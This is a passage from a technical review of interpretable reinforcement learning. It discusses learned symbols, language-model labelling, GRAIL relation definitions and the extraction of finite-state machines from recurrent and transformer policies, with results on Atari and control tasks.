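All of these agents start with propositions that people chose. Sartor, Oddi and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems*, built an agent that creates its own propositions. It plays the Treasure Game, in which it must find a treasure in a maze of ladders, levers and locked doors and carry it back to the top. It starts with five basic moves and a list of sensor readings, such as its own coordinates and the angle of each lever. These readings are much easier to work with than pixels.

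The agent first discovers skills, such as "go left until it is possible to go down". It tries them out, groups the states in which each skill ended, and turns the groups into symbols. A classifier learns which states each skill can start from. The agent then repeats the cycle with more data, so its symbols change with experience. After ten cycles in a medium-sized maze, it had 26 symbols and 716 rules, which a planner used to produce a 21-step solution.

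Sartor and colleagues compared ways of exploring but did not test the agent against a hand-written model. In the largest maze, over ten trials of 15 cycles, the share of trials with a working plan never exceeded 10% when the agent explored at random. The share reached about 20% when the agent used its plans to travel to randomly chosen places it had already visited, and 90% when it travelled to the farthest of those places.

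The symbols have names like symbol_5. To find out what they meant, Sartor and colleagues drew the game states that each one covered. Two symbols corresponded to horizontal positions, one to a pulled lever and one to the bottom floor. People no longer have to write the symbols, but they have to interpret them and may get this wrong.

One symbol seemed to mean "on the top ladder", which is where the agent starts. The correct 21-step plan begins like this:

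1. Climb down the ladder.
2. Go left until it is possible to go down.
3. Pull the lever.
4. Go right to the next stairs.

But the symbol was noisy. In some of the states behind it, the agent was at the top of the ladder, and in others it was almost on the floor below. So when the game began, the system sometimes classified the agent as already at the foot of the ladder, and the planner left out step 1 because its result seemed to be true.

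The shortened plan fails because it relies on a wrong description of where the agent is. The agent is supposed to walk left, pull the lever and go on to the stairs, and under the plan's rules each step makes the next one possible. But the agent is still at the top of the ladder with a wall beside it, so it cannot walk left.

That failure is at least visible. In SDRL and SORL, a mistake could stay hidden because the function that decides whether a skill is complete also triggers the bonus for completing it. Suppose it marks the explorer as having reached the right ladder when he is still ten pixels away. The network gets its bonus at that point, so it learns to stop there, and its success rate approaches 100%. If the next skill learns to cover the missing distance, the agent can still score 400. The plan would then be wrong about what each skill does, but neither the score nor the success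 rates would show it. If the function wrongly marked the key as picked up, the mistake would be easier to notice, since the game would not award the 100 points.

### Do names keep their meaning?

A language model can replace names like symbol_5 with words. Yao and colleagues added one to SORL to label its skills. People still supply the propositions, and in OfficeWorld the prompt also lists the permitted words. The model receives the values of four facts before and after a skill. If the robot had coffee before and has delivered it after, the label is act(coffee, office). When a new skill gets the same label as a stored one, the agent reuses the stored skill. The agent learned faster than SORL in OfficeWorld, whether the simple tasks or the combined task came first. Yao and colleagues give no results for a competing method on Montezuma's Revenge.

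The labels provide little new evidence about what the agent does, because the language model doesn't observe the agent acting. It only describes a change in the propositions, so any error in the propositions carries over into the label. The prompt also includes an instruction to begin each label where the previous one ended, if the two are logically connected. A series of labels may therefore read like a coherent story partly because of this instruction. Yao and colleagues do not report checking whether the labels were accurate.

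A more direct approach is to keep the words and let the agent learn what they mean. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) does this for relations such as "left of" and "close by", which need different definitions in different games. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, being left of a ladder matters only if the ladder is on the same platform. In Seaquest, being left of a diver can matter whatever the diver's depth.

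GRAIL starts with a list of relations, a set of rules that use them (for instance, go right if left of a ladder) and the positions of all objects, which a program reads from the game's memory. A language model writes the rules and a generic definition of each relation. GRAIL then trains a small network for each relation to earn reward while staying close to the generic definition. The weight on staying close can decrease during training, so that reward increasingly determines what each relation means.

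Shindo and colleagues first tested the rules alone in simplified games without enemies. The scores below are averages over three training runs, and where a row has two, the generic definitions came from GPT-4o and Claude respectively:

| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model, unchanged | 1,112 / 910 | 783 / 559 |
| Learned from reward only | 1,280 | 953 |
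| GRAIL | 3,540 / 3,625 | 874 / 981 |
| None (a purely neural PPO agent) | 1,045 | 453 |

GRAIL nearly matched the expert's definitions, but the language model's definitions were poor substitutes on their own. The results were more mixed in the full games, where a neural policy shared control with the rules. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's definitions had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the top of the screen only 0.79 times per episode, against 3.48 with the expert's definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with the expert's definitions scored 4,706 but never rescued all six divers, whereas GRAIL with GPT-4o's definitions did so about once per episode.

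These scores can't show whether the learned definition of "left of" still means left of. In the simplified Seaquest, definitions learned from reward alone scored almost as well as the expert's, although nothing tied them to the meanings of the words. In Kangaroo, GRAIL reached more goals as its definitions moved away from the language model's. Shindo and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was adapting the words to the game, but the same pattern could appear if the words were losing their meaning.

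The learned definitions themselves are better evidence. Each network has about 2,300 weights but only two inputs, the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects, so a single heat map can show everything it has learned. In Kangaroo, the maps for "left of ladder" mostly followed the platforms, as they should. In Skiing, "left of flag" came to mean left of and some way uphill from the flag, because the skier has to steer before reaching it. This definition makes sense for the game, but people would not guess it from the words.

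Other maps were wrong. Some versions of "left of ladder" responded to a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because reaching it earned such a large reward. An agent with the first fault might move right "because it is left of a ladder" that it cannot reach. The explanation would match the rule exactly but mislead anyone who took the words in their ordinary sense. Shindo and colleagues found these faults through their own inspection of the maps, mostly in agents they had trained with too little weight on the generic definitions. They did not test whether other people would interpret the words correctly.

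## How can a recurrent policy be turned into a finite-state machine?

Planner-based agents need symbols that people must either write or interpret. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) instead starts from a recurrent policy that already plays well. It converts the policy's memory vector into a limited set of discrete states, so that a person can write the policy out as a table. This method doesn't require people to supply symbols, but the resulting states are unnamed.

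The table describes a Moore machine, a finite set of states, each of which has an action. At every step, the machine receives an observation symbol, looks up the next state and takes that state's action. Suppose a robot drives along corridors and must turn left at a junction if the last lamp it passed was green, and right if it was red. Its machine needs two states for driving forward, one for each colour.

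A Moore machine network (MMN) works the same way, except that neural networks turn each image into a symbol and compute the next state and the action. Koul and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Train an ordinary recurrent policy.
2. Run it and record its memory vectors and its observation features, the numbers that its first layers extract from each image.
3. Train two quantized bottleneck networks (QBNs), one on the memory vectors and one on the features.
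4. Insert both into the policy and fine-tune the result.
5. Run the new network, record its transitions in a table and shrink the table.

### Rounding a vector to −1, 0 and 1

A QBN is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder E turns the input x into a code, and a decoder D reconstructs x from the code. In a QBN, each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1:

b(x) = D(round(E(x)))

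Training reduces the difference between x and b(x). According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), B units give 3^B possible codes. Four units give 81 codes and 64 units give about 3.4 × 10³⁰, although an agent visits very few of them.

Before rounding, the encoder has to squeeze each value into the range from −1 to 1. The usual function for this is tanh, but it is steep around zero, which makes it hard for a unit to learn to output 0. Koul and colleagues therefore used a function that is flat there:

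φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

| x | tanh(x) | Rounded | φ(x) | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.537 | 1 | 0.332 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 1 | 0.645 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1 | 0.946 | 1 |

With tanh, a unit gives 0 only if x is between about −0.55 and 0.55. With φ, the range widens to about ±0.79.

Rounding also causes a problem for training. Gradient descent adjusts a weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, but a change from 0.645 to 0.646 has no effect because both round to 1. The encoder would therefore learn nothing. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the network's output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient.

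Suppose a unit has x = 1, so that φ is 0.645 and the code is 1, and the error has a gradient of 2 with respect to the code, so a lower code would reduce the error. The estimator passes this 2 back as if the code were 0.645. The slope of φ at x = 1 is about 0.615, so the gradient for x is 2 × 0.615 = 1.23. If training could move x directly with a learning rate of 0.1, x would fall to about 0.88. A second step would take it to about 0.73, where φ is 0.45 and the code changes to 0.

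Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the gradient is biased, because it is the derivative of a function that the network doesn't compute. Koul and colleagues nevertheless found that it worked well for QBNs.

### Inserting the QBNs

The feature QBN goes between the image layers and the recurrent layer, and the memory QBN goes into the loop that carries the memory from one time step to the next. If both reconstructed their inputs perfectly, the agent would behave as before, but its memory would pass through a discrete code.

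In practice the reconstructions contain errors, and an error in the memory can affect every later step. Koul and colleagues therefore fine-tune the MMN on recorded play by the original agent, training it to match the original's probabilities for all actions. They found this much more stable than training it to pick the same action. One likely reason is that the probabilities carry more information. If the original gives 51% to left and 49% to right, the label "left" doesn't show that the choice was nearly a tie.

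### From recorded play to a small table

To extract the machine, Koul and colleagues run the MMN and list every distinct memory code as a state and every distinct feature code as an observation symbol. They then fill in the table with the transitions that occurred. For the robot in the corridor, it might look like this:

| State | Action | Green lamp | Red lamp | Light wall | Dark wall | Junction |
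|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Forward | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Forward | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | Turn left | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | Turn right | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The table is larger than it needs to be because training gives the network no reason to use only one code for each thing it remembers. A standard way to shrink such a machine, described in the University of Cambridge's *Sequential Logic Simplification*, is to group states with the same output and then split any group whose members lead to different groups:

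1. Grouping by action gives {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5}.
2. At a junction, states 1 and 2 lead to a left turn and state 3 to a right turn, so the first group splits into {1, 2} and {3}.
3. States 1 and 2 now lead to the same group for every symbol, so the procedure stops.

Koul and colleagues also merge observation symbols that always have the same effect, as light and dark walls do here. The minimal machine has four states and four symbols:

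| State | Action | Green lamp | Red lamp | Wall | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 and 2) | Forward | A | B | A | C |
| B (3) | Forward | A | B | B | D |
| C (4) | Turn left | A | B | A | C |
| D (5) | Turn right | A | B | B | D |

A and C have identical transitions but must stay separate because their actions differ.

This example has no empty cells, but real tables are mostly empty. One of the Pong machines had 380 states and 374 symbols, so its table had 142,120 cells, and the agent can have encountered only a small share of these combinations. The minimization algorithm that Koul and colleagues cite, published by Paull and Unger in 1959, is meant for incomplete tables. It can merge two states as long as their known transitions don't conflict.

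Gaps can therefore make a machine too simple. Suppose the robot never reached a junction after a red lamp while Koul and colleagues were recording. State 3 would have an empty cell under "Junction" and state 5 would be missing. With nothing to distinguish them, states 1, 2 and 3 would merge, and the machine would turn left at every junction. It would fit the recording perfectly, even though the network might well turn right after a red lamp.

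### Tests with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks for which they knew the minimal machine. In the Mode Counter environments, a hidden mode changes over time, and the agent must always choose the action that matches it. There are four modes and three versions of the task:

- In Amnesia, each observation reveals the current mode, so the agent needs no memory.
- In Blind, the observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed sequence that the agent can learn by counting steps.
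- In Tracker, an observation reveals the mode only when the mode has just begun, so the agent must remember the mode and count how long it lasts.

They trained recurrent policies with eight memory units by imitation of the known best policy, then converted each with four combinations of QBN sizes. Of the 12 MMNs, four were perfect as soon as the QBNs were in place, and fine-tuning made another seven perfect. One of those had scored only 78% before fine-tuning. Minimization reduced all 11 to the correct machine, with 4 states for Amnesia and 10 each for Blind and Tracker. (For one Blind agent, the published table lists 5 states before minimization and 10 after. Minimization can't add states, so this is presumably a misprint.)

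The Tracker agent with the smallest QBNs was the exception. It stayed at 98% and produced a machine with 50 states instead of 10. Each of its QBNs worked perfectly when inserted alone, so their combined errors caused the problem.

The second test used the seven Tomita grammars, a common benchmark in which a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and must accept or reject it. The symbols are already discrete, so only the memory needed a QBN, with either 8 or 16 units. Eleven of the 14 converted networks gave the correct minimal machine. For grammar 5, which accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, the network with the 16-unit QBN used 316 memory codes, and minimization reduced them to the correct 4 states.

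Koul and colleagues report failures only for grammar 6, which accepts a string if the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of three. Three states are enough to recognize this grammar, but the extracted machines had 11 and 12. The original network was only 99% accurate on it, so some of the error existed before the conversion. However, their results also show a failure on grammar 5 with the smaller QBN, where accuracy fell from 100% to 96% and the minimized machine had 115 states.

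In all of these failures, a slightly inaccurate network produced a machine that was several times too large. Two states can merge only if they agree on every known transition, so a few wrong transitions can keep many states apart. A large machine may therefore result from errors in the conversion as well as from a complicated policy.

### Six Atari games

For the Atari tests, the policies had four image layers and a memory of 32 numbers. Koul and colleagues trained them with A3C, which adjusts a policy network directly while learning to estimate the value of each state. The memory QBNs had 64 or 128 units and the feature QBNs had 100 or 400. Because the memory code had more units than the original memory had numbers, any compression came from the rounding.

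To give the QBNs more varied data, Koul and colleagues let the agent play normally for a random number of steps and then made it take random actions 30% of the time. The ranges below cover the four combinations of QBN sizes:

| Game | Original score | After insertion | Final MMN score | States before minimization | States after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
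| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In Pong, the smallest machine kept the perfect score of 21 with 3 states and 10 observation symbols. The conversion also didn't lower the score in Freeway or Bowling, and it lowered the Boxing score by at most 3 points. Freeway was a weak test, though, because the agent moved up at every step. This agent scored 21 in Freeway, while a published DQN scored 30.3.

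Minimization never changed a score, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same actions always led to the same screens in these deterministic games. If an agent plays a game the same way each time, it never reaches the empty cells of its table, so how minimization fills them can't affect the score.

The best Breakout MMN kept only 55% of the original score, and the best one for Space Invaders kept 79%. Larger QBNs did not reliably help, since the best Breakout result came from the smallest pair and the best Space Invaders result from the largest.

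Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare situations that the QBNs reconstruct badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after knocking out the whole wall of bricks. The original agent did this, but the MMN waited until the game timed out.

A QBN can easily miss such a moment because its training minimizes the average error. If the moment makes up one step in 2,000, even a very bad reconstruction of it barely affects the average. Fine-tuning uses recordings of the original agent's play, where the moment is just as rare. The random actions may not have helped either, since an agent that often moves at random is less likely to clear the wall. Koul and colleagues suggest looking for better ways to train QBNs on rare but critical states. VIPER already favours such states when it trains decision trees.

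The fire button may not explain the whole loss. A full wall in Breakout is worth 432 points, so scores of 377 to 423 suggest that the MMNs also missed some bricks, at least in some games.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) report a later conversion that was more successful in Space Invaders, where the machines scored 1,820, the same as the original agent in the 2018 tests. In Breakout, they scored only 404.

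### Is the result interpretable by construction?

Whether the machine explains the agent depends on which policy plays the game. Milani and colleagues object that researchers treat the machine as equivalent to the original agent even though the conversion changes the agent. In their view, the agent acts as though it were following the machine but does not work that way internally. This criticism is fair if the original network keeps playing. In Breakout, for instance, the machine would incorrectly describe what that network does after clearing the wall.

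The objection is weaker if the MMN itself chooses the actions. Earlier methods for extracting state machines from recurrent networks produced a separate model, whereas Koul and colleagues put the discrete codes into the network itself. The scores in the table come from running the MMNs, so they already reflect any performance lost in the conversion.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* why the codes have to be inside the loop. In one task, a robot must remember two yes-or-no facts, or 2 bits. They attached a discrete readout to a recurrent network but let the network keep its continuous memory. The readout contained only 1.06 bits and the rest of the information passed through the unmeasured continuous memory, so anyone relying on the readout would have underestimated what the robot remembered.

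A third option is to use the minimized machine to play. It still needs the image layers and the encoder to produce its symbols, and unlike the MMN, it has no reliable transition for a state and symbol that never occurred together in the recording.

Qing and colleagues' strict definition of self-explainability requires a policy to be transparent throughout training. None of these policies meets it, because the original recurrent policy learned with an ordinary continuous memory. By the broader definition, the Moore machine network is self-explainable, but only in its memory and not in the layers that process the image.

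The Atari agents were trained with A3C, not DQN, and produced action probabilities instead of Q-values. Their machines therefore show which action follows which observation but don't estimate the action's value. The method doesn't depend on A3C. The Mode Counter and Tomita policies learned by imitation, and Danesh and colleagues also analysed an agent trained with R2D2, a recurrent relative of DQN.

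### Training with discrete memory from the start

An MMN would meet even the stricter definition if it had discrete memory throughout training. Koul and colleagues tried this on Atari, but none of the networks played well. Later researchers have had some success training such networks directly, although on simpler problems.

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (2025), which describes work from around 2002 despite its online date, presents three algorithms that use gradient methods to train finite-state controllers for POMDPs, decision problems in which observations do not fully reveal the state. Two of the algorithms learn from simulated experience without a model of the environment.

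*State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) applies a similar restriction to modern recurrent networks. After each step, the network compares its memory with a fixed number of learned vectors and moves to one of them or to a mixture. A follow-up, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022), tested this on the first Tomita grammar, which accepts only strings of 1s. The network had ten states available but used only the minimum number needed. Koul and colleagues' networks for the same grammar used 13 or 28 codes before minimization reduced them to 2. Direct training therefore succeeded here, but on a very easy grammar.

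Hudák and colleagues compared direct training with conversion on harder problems. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the direct method, which optimizes a finite-state controller with exact gradients computed from a known model. For the conversion, Hudák and colleagues trained a recurrent network and then a discrete copy of it. Each method had an hour to find a controller that would do well in the worst case across a family of environments. On the smallest problem, with 86 states, the direct method scored 299 and the conversion 295. On the largest, with 262,000 states, the direct method scored −2,114 and the conversion −87. The exact gradients took so much computation on the largest problem that the directly trained controller could have only one memory state, so the result reflects the computational demands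 of that method more than any general weakness of discrete memory.

The experiments by Li and colleagues are more informative about why direct training is difficult. Their policy, whose only memory is one code from a small set, learns by imitating an expert, using straight-through gradients. In the task with two yes-or-no facts, a robot sees which side to grasp and where to place an object, then waits. It needs four memory states during the wait and two after the grasp. When the wait lasted 20 steps, the policy learned to remember both facts in at most one run in eight, even with longer training or a gradual increase in difficulty.

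The results improved when Li and colleagues added a second training goal, predicting the expert's later actions from the current code and observation. All eight runs with the 20-step wait then retained both facts, as did 36 of 40 runs across five settings. When the robot worked from images, the number of runs with sufficient memory rose from 1 in 16 to 13 in 16, and the task completion rate rose from 14% to 65%.

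This suggests that the main difficulty is learning what to remember, since an observation may not affect any action until many steps later. In Koul and colleagues' approach, the ordinary recurrent network has already learned this. The QBNs only have to copy its memory at each moment, which is why they trained so quickly in the Mode Counter tests.

Discrete networks also seem to need more states for learning than for acting. In another task, Li and colleagues calculated that eight memory states were enough. None of 24 runs succeeded with eight codes, but 15 succeeded with 16 codes and 23 succeeded with 24 codes. Training a network with many spare states and minimizing it afterwards, as Koul and colleagues do, may therefore be better than training a small machine directly.

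Even with the extra training goal, the method of Li and colleagues failed on a maze in which the agent had to remember a cue for 100 steps. An ordinary recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers was more reliable. Small recurrent networks with continuous memory also failed, so the small memory may have been as much of a problem as the rounding.

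## Does a small state machine show what a policy is doing?

Koul and colleagues wanted their small machines to show how each policy uses its memory. In the three-state machine for Pong, each observation symbol always led to the same state, whatever the previous state, so they concluded that this policy needed no memory. The Bowling machine had only one observation symbol, so the policy was open-loop, meaning that its actions did not depend on what it observed. It played an opening sequence of actions and then repeated a loop. The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing seemed to use both memory and observations, but Koul and colleagues had not yet worked out what the states or symbols meant.

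Danesh and colleagues, including Koul and Fern, tried this and decided that minimal machines were a poor place to start.

### What minimization hides

Minimization merges states according to their actions and transitions, regardless of what is happening in the game. In MsPacman, one state of the minimal machine covered an early screen full of rewards, a late screen with few left, a moment with a ghost very close and a moment with no threat. In Boxing, a single state covered landing a punch, taking one and standing far from the opponent. Such states are hard to describe in words.

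Merging can also create decisions that the full machine does not contain. Suppose a robot always drives the same circuit, and a recording of its policy gives this machine:

| State | Action | Next observation | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward | Poster | 2 |
| 2 | Forward | Window | 3 |
| 3 | Turn left | Plant | 4 |
| 4 | Forward | Door | 1 |

Each state has one recorded successor, so the robot is just following a four-step routine. But states 1, 2 and 4 have the same action and no conflicting transitions, so minimization can merge them into one state, F. In the new machine, the robot in state F keeps going forward after a poster or a door and turns left after a window, so the window now looks like the reason for the turn.

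Both machines fit the recording. If a robot's route never varies, it could find its place by counting steps or by looking around, and we can't tell from the recording which it does.

The same thing happened with real agents. Danesh and colleagues call a state a decision point if the next state depends on the observation. One of their Boxing machines had 1,274 states and no decision points. After minimization it had 19 states, all of them decision points. One of their Pong machines also had no decision points among its 383 states, which suggests that the policy plays from memory and ignores the screen. Koul and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from their small Pong machine.

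### Finding the decisions and testing them

Danesh and colleagues therefore keep the full machine and simplify only the diagram. They replace a chain of states without branches with a single arrow labelled with the chain's length, and combine parallel arrows between the same two states. If the policy always repeats a loop a fixed number of times, they unroll it so that leaving the loop doesn't look like a choice. A person can also mark and collapse the warm-up and closing periods of a game, when actions have no effect. None of this changes the agent's behaviour, and the states that remain are its decision points.

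Danesh and colleagues examine what a decision depends on by comparing two screens that led to different branches. Their tool, differential attention, uses integrated gradients, which divides the difference between two network outputs among the input pixels. For example, if a unit of the feature encoder gives 0.9 for one screen and −0.1 for the other before rounding, the pixels' contributions add up to 1. The tool computes these contributions for every unit whose rounded value differs between the screens and averages their absolute values into one heat map.

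In Pong, the diagram for a machine with 384 states had only one decision point, at the start of each round, with three possible loops. The policy was responding to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, whose screens were otherwise almost identical. Without this detail, the heat map would seem to show a sensible basis for the decision, because it highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles.

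A heat map can't show whether such a response is useful, so they test it by functional pruning:

1. Take a decision point and remove its least-used branch.
2. Whenever the machine would have taken that branch, send it down the most-used one instead.
3. Run the machine. Restore the branch if the score falls by more than a set tolerance.
4. Repeat with the other branches and decision points.

Danesh and colleagues illustrate an unnecessary decision with a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. The temperature determines the route, but the driver would arrive just as well without checking it.

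These are their results, with the larger pair of bottleneck networks for each Atari game and the smaller pair for the three control tasks at the bottom:

| Environment | States before pruning | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
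| MsPacman | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

All seven Atari policies could become open-loop without losing a point. The result was the same with the smaller bottleneck networks and with agents trained by R2D2, including one that scored about 390,000 in Seaquest. (Danesh and colleagues write that R2D2 did better than A3C in every game, but their own figures for Bowling are 18 and 19, against 60.)

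One MsPacman result is a strong reason to be cautious about heat maps. At one decision point, the map mainly highlighted a spot that the player's character occupied on one screen but not the other, and it highlighted a ghost less strongly. A person would probably infer that the agent was dodging the ghost. But when pruning removed every such decision from the machine, the score rose by 20 points.

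The pruned machine is a different policy, which limits what pruning can show about the original. The original Pong agent chose its loop by the position of the ball. The test shows that this choice did not affect the score, but not that the agent ignored the ball.

### Tasks where observations matter

In the three control tasks, which include some randomness such as a random starting position, the small machines did show what the policy was doing. In CartPole, the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The pruned machine pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity passes a positive threshold and then pushes right, using both velocity and angle to decide when to switch back. In Acrobot, the agent must swing up a two-link arm. It applies torque in one direction while the arm rises, and reverses when the lower link can go no higher.

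Danesh and colleagues found the Lunar Lander machine much harder to summarize as a whole, though they could explain individual decisions. At the first decision point, the agent chose between its main, left and right engines according to the craft's horizontal and vertical speed. At most others, the distance to the ground was the main factor.

Lunar Lander also shows that minimization can lower the score, which the Atari tests could not reveal. With the larger bottleneck networks, minimization shrank the machine from 1,389 states to 19, and the score fell from 204.9 to 147. Functional pruning left 1,321 states and a score of 197.3. Minimization probably lowers the score because a random environment takes the machine into cells of its table that were empty in the recording.

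### Did the games make this inevitable?

One objection to the Atari result is that in deterministic games like these, an agent can replay any successful game without looking at the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with the Brute, an algorithm that records the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one. In Space Invaders, it averaged 1,432 points, while a DQN averaged 673. They then added "sticky actions", a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action instead of the new one. The Brute's average fell to 148, while the DQN's was 687.

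Danesh and colleagues reply that a recurrent network will not necessarily learn an open-loop solution just because one exists. Most of their networks did not, since the machines extracted from them had decision points before pruning. They were surprised by how little those decisions contributed, because one might expect a network to use the screen to learn a more general way of playing.

The reply is fair, but the objection still limits what pruning can establish. Danesh and colleagues tested the pruned machines in the same deterministic games, where reacting to the screen has no value as long as the replay works. A better test, which they don't report, would run both the original network and its pruned machine with sticky actions. If only the network still played well, its reactions to the screen would have been useful. The DQN results can't replace this test, because that agent trained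 with sticky actions before Machado and colleagues measured its score with them. Machado and colleagues do cite an experiment with evolved networks in which a version that memorized its moves did much worse under mild randomness than one trained with some noise.

When Danesh and colleagues tried their method on stochastic Atari games, they did not get readable machines. Different episodes shared some states but mostly passed through separate ones, so the diagram was closer to a collection of recordings of individual episodes than to a compact set of rules. They suggest that the bottleneck networks may be separating situations that the policy treats alike, or that the policy may consist of many memorized fragments and match each new screen to the nearest one. In the second case, the large machine would be accurate, and a better extraction method could not make it small.

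### Checking a controller formally

A computer may be able to check a state machine that nobody can summarize. Hudák and colleagues extract finite-state controllers from recurrent policies mainly for this purpose. A controller and a known model of the environment together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. A program called a model checker can then calculate the controller's expected reward without playing any games.

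Suppose the robot in the corridor has seen a lamp and must remember its colour until the junction. After each stretch of wall, there is a 25% chance that the junction comes next and a 75% chance of another stretch. The controller has a small fault and loses the colour 2% of the time on each further stretch, after which it always turns the wrong way. If V is its chance of turning correctly, then

V = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.98 × V

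V = 0.25 / 0.265 ≈ 0.943

This includes corridors of every length, even very long ones that might never occur in a simulation.

Hudák and colleagues did this for much larger problems. The table below compares the estimated value of each network, from simulation, with the exact value of its extracted controller. The last column is for controllers built by SAYNT, a planner that works directly from the model:

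| Problem | Environment states | Possible observations | Network | Extracted controller | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 11,000 | 2,700 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| Network | 117,000 | 3,700 | −12.56 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The extracted controllers lost little performance and had only three memory states each, but they are still hard to read. Their actions depend on the observation as well as the memory state, so the controller for Evade needs a table of up to 3 × 158,000 = 474,000 entries, each giving probabilities instead of a single action. A Moore machine, which has one action per state, would generally need more states. In the extreme case, *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) shows that a controller with one memory state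 may need as many states as there are actions when written as a Moore machine. The paper uses decision trees to make the tables smaller, but concludes that even a small controller is not an intuitive explanation until somebody works out an explanation by hand.

As with Moore machines, the result holds for the controller, not the network it imitates. On a harder task, where one policy had to handle thousands of variants of an environment, the gap between the controller and the network grew as the network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues gave the controller a continuous memory, so the limit on memory had caused it.

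Researchers who verify neural networks are sceptical of this route. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) rate an earlier controller-based method as only partly ready for use. A fully ready method, by their definition, works on trained policies without substantial abstraction. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) object that dividing a continuous memory into discrete states becomes exponentially harder as the memory grows. Hudák and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fixing the number of memory states in advance, but they risk choosing too few.

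Marzari and Marchesini check the network itself. For a given observation, they sample memory vectors that could have arisen in real play and estimate the share that lead to an unwanted action, with a stated margin of error and confidence level. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Their estimate applies to the original policy, but the method doesn't produce a description of the policy that a person can read.

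### When the machine and the network disagree

Other researchers have extracted machines from networks that learned known rules, so the machines can be checked against those rules. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, worked with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their transformers were tiny, with one layer, and learned to track simple rules about strings of 0s and 1s. The extraction algorithm chooses strings, runs the network on them and builds a machine that gives the same outputs. It then looks for a string on which the machine and the network differ. If it finds one, it corrects the machine and searches again.

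The method recovered the correct machine from 19 of 21 networks, but two of those successes, both for Parity, are misleading. In Parity, the network must track whether the number of 1s is odd. The networks had trained on strings of 32 symbols. On strings of 100 symbols, the three Parity networks were right only 46% of the time over the last ten positions, and their extracted machines matched their answers about half the time, no better than guessing. The search for disagreements had probably covered only shorter strings. Anyone who read the two-state machine would wrongly conclude that the network could track parity in strings of any length.

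In another test, the machines exposed a fault in the networks. Adriaensen and Maene trained three transformers on a rule that accepts only strings of 1s, but the training examples were all accepted strings. The networks learned to accept everything, and the extracted machines, which matched their answers on every test string, had no state for rejection. Adriaensen and Maene also show that a network can get perfect sequence accuracy, a common measure, after learning the wrong rule, so an extracted machine can reveal a mistake that this measure misses.

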